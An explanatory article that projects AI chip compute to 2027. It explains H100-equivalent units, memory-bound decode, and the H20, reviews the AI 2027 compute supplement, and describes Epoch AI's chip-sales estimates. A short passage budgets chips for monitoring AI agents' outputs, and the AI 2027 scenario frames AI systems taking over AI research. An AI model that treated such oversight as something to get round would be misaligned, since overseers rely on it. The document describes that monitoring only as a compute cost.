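# Projecting the inference compute available by 2027: AI chips counted in H100-equivalents and the number of models they can run

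## H100-equivalents and what running a model asks of a chip

Inference means running a trained AI model, for example to answer a question, write a program or work through a task as an agent. At large scale, it takes place on AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its chips GPUs, while Google designs its own TPUs and Amazon its own Trainium chips. The supply of AI chips limits how many models can run at once and how fast, so forecasters of AI progress try to estimate how much of this capacity the world, or one company, will have at a given date. The year 2027 has drawn special attention since April 2025, when the scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems taking over AI research in that year, with hundreds of thousands of copies running at once.

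Forecasters usually start by converting chips of different makes and ages into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s they are worth, and adding them up. They then estimate how many copies of a given model the total could run. The conversion is based on how fast a chip calculates, but the number of copies depends at least as much on how fast the chip can read its memory, and a chip can be fast at one and slow at the other.

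### The unit

A language model is a long series of layers, each with large tables of numbers, called weights, set during training. To process text, the chip turns it into numbers and multiplies them by one table after another. This matrix multiplication makes up most of the work, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, so the obvious measure of a chip is its peak arithmetic rate. Engineers state this rate in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second on numbers with a fractional part.

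The research organisation Epoch AI, in its database *AI Chip Sales*, took the H100 as its reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a count of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a count of operations. Its formula is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The figure of 1,979 trillion is the H100's own rate, so one H100 counts as exactly one.

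"8-bit" refers to precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits increases both rounding error and speed. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's Hopper, can also calculate in 4 bits. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) still uses 8-bit figures to compare the two generations, on the grounds that leading AI companies used 8 bits more than 4 even on Blackwell chips.

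"Dense" means the rate excludes structured sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because two of every four weights are zero. Nvidia's H100 specifications list the sparse rate, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing one chip's sparse rate by another's dense rate overstates the ratio by a factor of two.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, instead rates the H100 at about 15,800 units of "total processing performance", a measure that US export rules also use. It equals trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100's 8-bit rate, that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate gives the same result because the chip runs half as fast at twice the bit length. The two bases therefore agree when a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves, but they can differ otherwise.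 IFP puts the 4-bit rate of the B300, a late Blackwell chip, at three times its 8-bit rate, so its total processing performance is 50% higher when calculated from the 4-bit rate.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 0.66 H100e per chip. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon reported in February 2026 are therefore equivalent to roughly 920,000 H100s.

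Nvidia's GB200 is a module that joins two Blackwell GPUs to one CPU, and forecasters count each GPU separately. A Blackwell GPU sold on its own, the B200, does 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second according to Lenovo Press, which makes it 2.27 H100e. The same GPU inside a GB200 is rated about 10% higher, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and Epoch AI counts it as 2.53 H100e. Over a million GPUs, the difference between the two ratings comes to about 260,000 H100e.

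### Prefill and decode

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they run in two stages. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once, passing thousands of tokens through each layer together, so it can use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. In the second stage, decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token.

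During decode, the chip must also read the KV cache. The model's attention layers relate each token to earlier ones using two sets of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values. The chip stores these in the cache so that it does not have to recalculate them at every step. The cache grows with the text, and the chip usually reads all of it for each token it generates.

Whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip's speed depends on how many operations a task needs for each byte it reads. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 590 operations per byte. Engineers call this threshold the ridge point. If a task needs fewer operations per byte, the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives; if it needs more, arithmetic is the limit. The ridge point varies with the version of the chip and the numerical precision. *Dissecting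 GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts it at 214 for 16-bit work on the H100 NVL, a variant with slower arithmetic and faster memory.

Qwen3 32B, an open-weight Chinese model, illustrates the difference between the stages. Its 32 billion weights fill about 32 gigabytes at 8 bits each. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, calculates that after 8,000 tokens of text, the KV cache takes up 1.07 gigabytes and writing one more token takes about 80 billion operations. At its peak rates, an H100 needs 9.9 milliseconds to read the weights and the cache, and 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. A single user would therefore get about 100 tokens per second, and the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

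During prefill, when the model processes its input, however, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Even without the attention calculations, an input of 8,000 tokens requires about 510 trillion operations, which take 0.26 seconds, while reading the weights once takes 0.01 seconds.

Operators use much of the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means serving many requests together so that one pass over the weights produces a token for each. With 40 requests of 8,000 tokens each, the H100 in the example reads 75 gigabytes per step, which takes 22 milliseconds. Each user gets 45 tokens per second, less than half the earlier speed, but the chip produces about 1,800 in total, eighteen times as many as before. Batch size is therefore one of the inputs that most affect any estimate of how many copies a fleet can run, and larger batches make each copy slower.

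Memory capacity limits the gain from batching before arithmetic does. Requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache. At 8,000 tokens per request, about 44 requests fill the H100's 80 gigabytes. At 32,000 tokens, each cache grows to 4.3 gigabytes and only 11 requests fit. By StepFun's formula, arithmetic becomes the limit in the layers that hold most of the weights when the batch size reaches half the ridge point at 8-bit precision, which is nearly 300 requests on an H100.

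The required batch is even larger for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) finds that this sparsity multiplies the required batch by 18 for a model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active per token. Companies spread such models over many chips partly to make room for batches that large.

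Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the bytes of weights a chip must read during decode, regardless of the precision it calculates in. Hopper chips cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, but IFP notes that they can store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8. In the Qwen example, this would shrink the weights to 16 gigabytes and nearly double a single user's speed, although the chip's H100e would stay the same.

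### The H20: one chip, several equivalents

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. US export rules capped both the total processing performance of chips sold there and that performance relative to chip size, so Nvidia reduced the arithmetic speed of its Hopper design and kept the fast memory. An official specification sheet is hard to find. When a would-be buyer, 12150073, asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, the reply was to contact the sales team. But Liu, who models a working cluster of H20s at a Chinese insurance group, and StepFun both give 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware lists the same bandwidth and 96 gigabytes of memory. The brokerage Bernstein, quoted by Epoch AI, put the chip's total processing performance at 2,368, which is exactly 296 trillion operations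 per second multiplied by the 8-bit length, with the trillions dropped.

The H20 is equivalent to 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed (296 ÷ 1,979) and 1.19 by memory bandwidth (4.0 ÷ 3.35). Dean sets the H100's bandwidth at 3.6 terabytes per second, halfway between the figures for two versions of the chip, which lowers the H20's bandwidth ratio to 1.11. Press descriptions are similarly divided. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, wrote before mass production began that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference, while Tom's Hardware called it 3.3 to 6.69 times slower in AI work.

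| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100s by bandwidth (3.35 basis) | H100s by bandwidth (3.6 basis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 8.0 | 2.39 | 2.22 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

The H200's arithmetic and memory also give different H100-equivalents, though the gap is smaller than the H20's. Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic and improved only the memory, an upgrade that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as aimed at decode. The B200 improved both by nearly the same factor, so a forecaster counting a fleet of H100s and B200s gets a similar total from either measure. The choice of measure matters much more for a fleet with many H20s. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped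 about a million H20s in 2024, which is equivalent to 150,000 H100s by arithmetic and 1.2 million by memory.

A whole job includes both reading the input and writing the answer, so neither number is enough on its own. An H20 running Qwen3 32B, again at peak rates and with 40 requests in the decode batch, takes 1.7 seconds to process an 8,000-token input that an H100 handles in 0.26, but then writes the answer 1.19 times as fast as the H100. Over the whole job, the H20 does the work of 0.27 H100s for a 500-token answer and 0.52 for a 2,000-token answer. The figure moves towards 0.15 for long inputs with short replies, and towards 1.19 for short questions that need long chains of reasoning.

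How chips compare during decode also depends on the model's design. StepFun calculated the cost of running the attention layers on an H20 and on an H800, a chip with the H100's arithmetic rate and bandwidth. With rental prices removed, its results imply that at 8,000 tokens of context one H20 equals about 1.05 H800s for Qwen3 32B but only 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's attention does 512 operations for every byte of cache, far above the H20's ridge point of 74, so the H20's arithmetic rate limits it even during decode.

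Liu gets a result more favourable to the H20, finding that memory still limits the decode step as a whole when 16 of the chips run a model of DeepSeek's design. The two calculations, neither of which is a measurement, assume different batch sizes. StepFun's batches are so large that reading the weights is negligible, whereas Liu's has 64 requests, and at that size the weights still account for about half or more of the memory traffic. The rental prices StepFun used, $0.80 an hour for the H20 and $2 for the H800, imply a ratio of 0.4, between the extremes.

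H100e is still a reasonable unit for training and prefill, which are usually limited by arithmetic speed. Agents spend much of their time in decode, so Dean switches to bandwidth units for running them. Other analysts prefer a chip's measured output to its arithmetic or bandwidth specification.

### What a total counts

Forecasts in H100-equivalents can differ in which chips they count. Epoch AI's sales figures include chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not a data centre has switched them on, and don't subtract retired chips. In its estimates for individual AI companies, Epoch AI allows between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to operation. If the market grows 2.25-fold a year, as Dean expects, a one-quarter lag means that 18% fewer chips are in operation than have been sold, and a two-quarter lag means a third fewer. Company statements can also be vague about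 whether chips are in operation. Amazon described its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or running.

The stock of chips installed at a given date also differs from the number added during a year, but the two are easy to confuse when growth is fast because they are then closer in size. Dean forecasts that 60 million H100e of new chips will be added in 2027 and that the stock will be 100 million H100e at the end of the year. Using the 60 million figure for the stock would understate the world's capacity by 40%.

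Forecasters often estimate a company's chip count from its gigawatts, so they need to know what equipment the power figure covers. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Including its share of a server, each H100 draws 1,275 watts, by Epoch AI's figures, and switches and other computing equipment bring the total, called IT power, to about 1,450. Cooling and other building loads multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7. One gigawatt would thus supply 1.4 million H100s if it powered only the chips, about 690,000 if it is IT power, and between 400,000 and 630,000 if it is the power of the whole building. The chip's generation matters as much, since a gigawatt of IT power used for GB200s supports 1.2 million H100e.

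All these figures use peak rates, which chips do not reach in practice. In tests on the H20 cluster, Liu measured 81% of the stated memory bandwidth and 89% of the stated 8-bit arithmetic rate. Those tests exercised one part of the chip at a time, and chips can fall much further below their peak rates when running a whole model. Liu cites measurements in which chips with fast memory, serving a single request, reached about 27% of the speed their specifications allow, because of delays in launching each piece of work.

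Chips fall short of their rated performance by different proportions, so converting them to H100s from those ratings is inaccurate. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's processing performance on paper, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found it performs about 60% as well.

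## The AI 2027 forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems soon surpass its human researchers. In its two endings, OpenBrain either races on or slows down. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explained in a later note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

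Romeo Dean, one of AI 2027's five authors, wrote its compute supplement. He forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will reach 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, ten times the 10 million he estimated for March 2025. He also forecasts what share of the chips the leading company will use and how it will divide them among its tasks. These calculations underlie two predictions on the AI Futures Project's *Research* page: that companies will train AIs with 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, and that hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants will be at work inside a company by 2027.

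### Better chips and more of them

Dean splits the growth in computing power into two factors. Newer chips do more arithmetic on the same area of silicon, and here Dean extends a historical trend from Epoch AI of 1.35-fold growth a year. Factories also produce more chips, and Dean expects this output to grow 1.65-fold a year, counted by area, so that a chip twice the size of an H100 counts as two. Together the factors give 1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23, or roughly the 2.25-fold growth a year that Dean states. The calculation for 2027 is:

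25 million H100-sized chips × 2.4 times the H100's arithmetic per unit of area = 60 million H100e

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced (H100-sized) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Arithmetic per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e produced | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| H100e in stock at year end | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
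| Hardware cost per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1,000B |
| Power per H100e | 1,300 W | 1,000 W | 750 W | 700 W | 550 W |
| Power of all AI data centres | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The series starts in 2023, when Dean estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e, including about 650,000 actual H100s. Dean assumes Nvidia's shipments were 60% of the market, which gives a total of 2 million H100e for that year, and adds an assumed 2 million from earlier years. Adding the production of each later year gives 105 million for 2027. The forecast of 100 million is slightly lower because Dean assumes chips remain usable for only about four years.

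The stock at the end of 2027 depends heavily on production that year. If factories only repeated their 2026 output of 25 million H100e, the stock would reach about 65 million.

A small part of the 2027 figure also depends on events in the scenario. The 1.35 trend would bring arithmetic per unit of area to 2.2 times the H100's, but Dean raises this to 2.4 because AI systems there help companies design inference chips. Without that increase, production would be 55 million and the stock 95 million.

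Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's count of chips sold was more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Dean bases the 1.65-fold annual growth in output on an assessment of the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints most AI chips on silicon discs called wafers. In 2023, its two most advanced families of production lines made about 2.5 million wafers, enough for 70 million working chips of the H100's size at about 28 per wafer. AI chips used about 3% of this capacity. The 25 million H100-sized chips that Dean forecasts for 2027 would need 36% of the 2023 capacity, or about 20% of the 2027 capacity if TSMC expands by 15% a year. Dean therefore expects wafer supply to limit production only after 2027, when growth in output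 would slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

Advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory through dense connections, has much less spare capacity. AI chips already fill most of TSMC's packaging lines. Reports suggested that TSMC expanded these lines 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, and the company announced further growth of 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expects TSMC to beat that plan and double capacity every year. But newer chips are harder to package, so more of them fail and TSMC has to convert lines to new requirements. Dean therefore divides the doubling by 1.2, which gives growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

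The Korean company SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), projected 1.6-fold growth in demand for it. Dean again assumes that capacity doubles and divides by 1.2, this time because manufacturers are moving from stacks of 8 memory chips to stacks of 12 and 16.

Both the doubling and the discount are judgements, and the forecast is very sensitive to them. Without the discount, the forecast stock at the end of 2027 would be about 160 million H100e. If output grew at the 1.6-fold rate the manufacturers had announced, the stock would be about 92 million without the discount and about 60 million with it.

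Enverus, an energy research firm, also names advanced packaging as the main near-term bottleneck. In its base case, yearly AI chip production, measured by the power the chips draw, rises from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 gigawatts in 2030, growing 1.5-fold a year. In Dean's forecast, production measured the same way grows 1.9-fold a year from 2023 to 2027. The two forecasts could be compatible, because the Enverus average includes the years after 2027, when Dean also expects slower growth.

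Enverus estimates that in 2025 AI used 20–25% of the world's capacity for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints a chip's finest layers. Dean's 9 million H100-sized chips for that year would take up only 13% of TSMC's 2023 wafer capacity. The two measures differ because Enverus counts the whole AI ecosystem, but its figure suggests that the limit on chip printing is closer than Dean thought. In the compute forecast for the scenario *Europe 2031* (2026), which builds on Dean's, EUV lithography is the main bottleneck, and growth in global AI compute slows from about 2.2-fold a year in 2026 to 1.25-fold by 2031.

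### A trillion dollars and 62 gigawatts

At $15,000 each, 60 million H100e cost $900 billion. That price covers servers and networking, while Dean's total of $1 trillion for 2027 also includes buildings, cooling and energy. The remaining $100 billion would have to cover these for 33 gigawatts of new capacity. For 2025, the same subtraction leaves $125 billion for 6 gigawatts. Unless data centres become far cheaper to build, $1 trillion is too little for the number of chips in the forecast.

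Nvidia's sales also suggest that spending will exceed Dean's figure. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, an annual rate of $430 billion. The company expects total revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026). That implies well over $600 billion for Nvidia alone, excluding spending on buildings, electricity and other companies' chips. Higher spending may not mean more chips, however, because Dean's forecast assumes that the cost per H100e falls by a quarter in 2027.

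Dean estimates that the 60 million H100e added in 2027 would draw 33 gigawatts, at 550 watts each. Together with the 29 gigawatts of 2026, that makes 62 gigawatts. About 50 gigawatts of this would be in the United States, roughly 3.5% of the country's projected generating capacity.

Electricity never limits the number of chips in this model, since Dean forecasts the chips first and then works out the power they need. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an earlier study that Dean used for estimates of company fleets, instead forecast that power would be the first constraint on large training runs and chip manufacturing the second.

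### The prediction for Nvidia's Rubin chip

In the supplement, Dean supported the 1.35-fold trend with a prediction that Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, would do 6,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 2.4 times as many as the B200. Dean attributed the gain to a 1.2-fold larger chip, a 1.7-fold improvement from TSMC's move to a 3-nanometre process, and a 1.1-fold improvement from everything else. These factors multiply to 2.24, which would give 5,600 trillion.

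Rubin would then be six times as fast as the H100 on 2.4 times the area, so it would be 2.5 times as fast per unit of area. Growth of 1.35 times a year for three years gives almost the same number, 2.46. Nvidia announced more details at its conference in March 2025, but Dean noted that the forecast did not yet account for them.

Nvidia now sells the chip, and its specifications miss the prediction in both directions:

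| | Dean's prediction | Released Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillion) | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| H100s by 16-bit rate | 6 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | about 12,000 (implied) | 17,500 |
| H100e | 6 | 8.8 |
| Data-centre power per GPU | about 3,300 W | 2,500 W |

The power figure for the released chip comes from Nvidia's statement that a 100-megawatt site built to its own design holds 40,000 GPUs.

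Dean predicted the manufacturing process correctly. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to Hashrate Index's *Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*. The larger chip that Dean predicted did not appear. Lockwood's technical notes on Rubin list two pieces of silicon at the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, but Blackwell already had two pieces of nearly that size.

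In a LessWrong comment on *AI 2027*, Vladimir Nesov had anticipated that 8-bit performance would improve more than 16-bit performance. He estimated a gain of about 2 times at 16 bits, because the 3-nanometre process fits about 1.4 times as many transistors in the same area and better energy efficiency might allow a clock speed 1.4 times as high. For 8-bit work, Nvidia had announced a gain of 3.3 times. Dean, replying as romeo, agreed with the 16-bit estimate, having reached about the same figure after adjusting for chip size. The released chip has 1.6 times the 16-bit performance and 3.5 times the 8-bit performance of the Blackwell GPU in a GB200.

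By the usual 8-bit definition, Dean underrated Rubin by about a third. Rubin has roughly twice the area of an H100, so Dean's 25 million H100-sized chips would correspond to 12.5 million Rubins. If factories made nothing else, they would add 50 million H100e at the 16-bit rate or 110 million at the 8-bit rate. The forecast of 60 million lies between these figures, which differ by about a factor of two because of the choice of precision. Actual production in 2027 will include other chips, but that choice could still make a large difference to the total.

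Memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic for generating text, also improved faster than Dean expected. The supplement lists 19.2 terabytes per second for Rubin Ultra, a larger version for 2027. Nvidia's product page lists the same figure for the ordinary Rubin, down from 22 terabytes per second in a preliminary datasheet of June 2026. But the ordinary Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, while Dean expected the Ultra to have 768.

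Dean's timing was about right. He expected mass production in late 2026 and wide use in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that sales of Rubin systems reached $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

### Owners and users

To find the leading company's share, Dean tracks chip owners separately from chip users. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, while Google, Meta and xAI own much of what they use.

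For 2025, Dean estimates each owner's purchases from its announced spending. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion, and Dean assigns 70% of that, or $56 billion, to AI servers, which buys 2.4 million H100e at $23,000 each. The same method gives 2.2 million each for Amazon and Google, 1.6 million for Meta and 1.3 million for xAI. These five companies account for 9.7 million of the 11 million H100e in Dean's estimate of world production that year, compared with 3.25 million of 5 million in 2024. That leaves 1.3 million for everyone else, including Oracle, the cloud company CoreWeave and all of China. This is less than they got in 2024, so either the estimate of the five companies' purchases is too high or the estimate of world production is too low.

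In Dean's forecast, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each own 18% of the world's stock of AI compute by the end of 2027, and Meta and xAI own 9% each. The leading AI company has begun to build its own data centres and owns another 6%, at a cost of $90 billion. By 2026 there was little sign of AI companies building their own data centres. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners still owned virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic used.

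Among users, Dean starts with OpenAI, which reportedly spent $5.4 billion on computing in 2024. At $2.50 an hour, the rental price Dean used for a similar estimate in a discussion with Nesov, this would pay for about 250,000 H100s running all year. Dean assumes the number rose during the year to 460,000, about 5% of the world's stock.

The leading company's share then grows to 15–20% by the end of 2027, or 15 to 20 million H100e. Its fleet grows about 3.4-fold a year because the world stock grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. Dean expects the fleet to draw about 10 gigawatts. That is not far from OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives as "low double-digit" gigawatts.

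In the LessWrong discussion, Dean described OpenBrain's revenue as roughly that of whichever AI company is ahead, whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. The supplement uses OpenAI as its example because OpenAI had the most publicly available figures to start from.

 That, at least, is the likely reason, since Dean says only that the choice is an illustration.

### How the leading company divides its chips

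Dean calls the next step a best guess. Dean starts from estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and shifts the shares as AI systems take over more of the research.

| Share of the leading company's chips | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
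| Outside customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet (H100e) | 250,000 | 4M | 7M | 15M |

Synthetic data is text that models generate for training other models. Research automation means running AI agents that do the work of researchers, and research experiments are the tests that those agents and their human colleagues run. Dean expects experiments to grow the most because agents will produce plenty of ideas, and chips to test them on will become scarce. For the same reason, the agents' share stays at 6%. In late 2027 the company uses nearly six times as many chips for experiments as for the agents.

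The share of chips serving outside customers falls by more than half, but the fleet grows so much that the number serving them still rises from about 80,000 H100e to 2 million. Dean expects the company to delay releasing its best models and use them internally.

Some of the starting values are imprecise. Using 40% of 250,000 H100s for training throughout 2024 comes to 1.2 million H100-months. As support, Dean describes a four-month training run on 100,000 H100s and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number, which add up to only 650,000 H100-months.

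The customer share has better support. Dean calculates that 75,000 H100s running GPT-4o at 10% of their peak rate could process about 2 trillion tokens a day. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated 100 billion words a day. Dean adjusts that figure for later growth and for the text users put in, and also arrives at about 2 trillion tokens a day.

Dean assumes that monitoring is done by a model that uses a tenth as much compute and checks half of the text from customers and research agents, so it would need a twentieth of the chips those two uses need. This gives monitoring a share of 1.7% in 2024, close to the table's 2%, but only about 1% in late 2027, when the table has 4%.

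The 6% share for research automation matters most to the scenario, because Dean derives the hundreds of thousands of AI researchers from it. Doubling the share to 12% would double their number at the same speed with no extra chips. Research automation is only part of the company's inference. Generating synthetic data, serving customers and monitoring also involve running trained models, and together with research automation they take 45% of the fleet in late 2027, or nearly 7 million H100e.

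### What depends on the scenario

Dean labels the production and distribution forecasts "uncertain but informed", and gives the same label to the later parts on research automation and on the industry's costs and revenue. But the supplement's summary describes those parts, along with the division of chips, as far more dependent on the scenario's rapid AI progress. That description fits the calculations better, since the number of agents depends on the guessed 6% and on how quickly models shrink in the scenario.

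*Europe 2031* notes that Dean's compute forecast does not depend on the scenario's other predictions about AI. This is nearly true of production, since only 5 million of the 100 million H100e come from AI-designed chips. The leading company's share depends more on them, because the company needs revenue to pay for its fleet, which Dean puts at $140 billion in 2027. When a reader questioned that revenue figure, Dean replied that *AI 2027* describes a plausible course on the faster side of what the team expected, and agreed that $140 billion was not a good median forecast without the scenario's progress in AI.

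Nesov also questioned the pace of construction. Rubin Ultra will follow Rubin by about a year with twice as much silicon per chip, which gives companies a reason to wait before filling several gigawatts of data centres with Rubin. Dean agreed that a company might reasonably wait without an urgent need for chips, but answered that the intelligence explosion begins to create that need in this part of the forecast, because companies want chips to run experiments and automated researchers.

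Events up to early 2026 supported the forecast of chips better than the forecast of their use. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, while the scenario's quantitative predictions as a whole were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The largest training run, however, may have been behind pace. Dean had expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026, four times the size of the previous one. Lifland and Kokotajlo were very uncertain, but their best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier.

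*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* evaluates fifteen predictions, seven of them about compute. It gives these seven less weight in the overall score because, according to a footnote, most of the uncertainty is about how capable an AI will result from a given amount of compute.

By November 2026, they had changed their minds about that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Dean co-wrote, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. That makes the shift of chips towards experiments and research agents that Dean projected more plausible than it looked in February,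 but the number of chips still depends on how fast the packaging and memory factories can expand.

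## Epoch AI's count of chips sold

Dean made the *AI 2027* forecast in early 2025, before factories had produced most of the chips in it. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* counts chips already sold, so readers can use it to check the forecast's early years and to project 2027 from a later starting point. Most chipmakers don't publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the count mainly from revenue.

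### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and splits it into computing and networking. Epoch AI starts from the computing part, usually 80–85% of the total, and assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It divides the hardware revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say when they present the results. It then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips sold, and converts that number into H100e.

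In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000, with a midpoint of about $37,000:

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 = about 300,000 GPUs

300,000 × 2.53 = about 750,000 H100e

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads the sales evenly over each fiscal quarter and reassigns them to calendar quarters. Roughly two-thirds of the 300,000 GPUs fall in 2024, and the database lists 201,000 for the last quarter of that year.

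Prices are hard to estimate because Nvidia sells some GPUs separately and others in complete servers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $36,000. Part of the cabinet's price is for networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. If the estimated price is 10% too high, the count will be about 9% too low.

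Epoch AI's model can be checked against a rare disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately, so the usual count would be 3 million. The model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell GPU, the model's total is about 900,000 H100e lower than Huang's, a gap equal to roughly 5% of the world total at the time.

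### Makers that publish less

Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips but not how many it ships. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, with about 65% of it from custom processors. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of this to Google. It estimates the price per chip by adding up the costs of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allowing for Broadcom's profit margin of around 60%. A TPU v7 that costs about $5,000 to make would therefore sell for about $12,500, and Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000.

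The estimate of computing power then depends heavily on the mix of TPU generations. At Epoch AI's prices, $12 billion would buy 2 million older v5p chips (0.9 million H100e) or 2.9 million newer v6e chips (2.7 million H100e). When Epoch AI revised its model in January 2026 to assume that Google switches generations faster, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%, according to its *Changelog*.

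Epoch AI first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from the buildings that house them. Satellite images and company statements suggested that two campuses built for Anthropic held about a million. Epoch AI then guessed that these campuses held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This method gave a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million chips, and the first published estimate was 2.5 million. After Amazon reported 1.4 million, Epoch AI adopted that figure.

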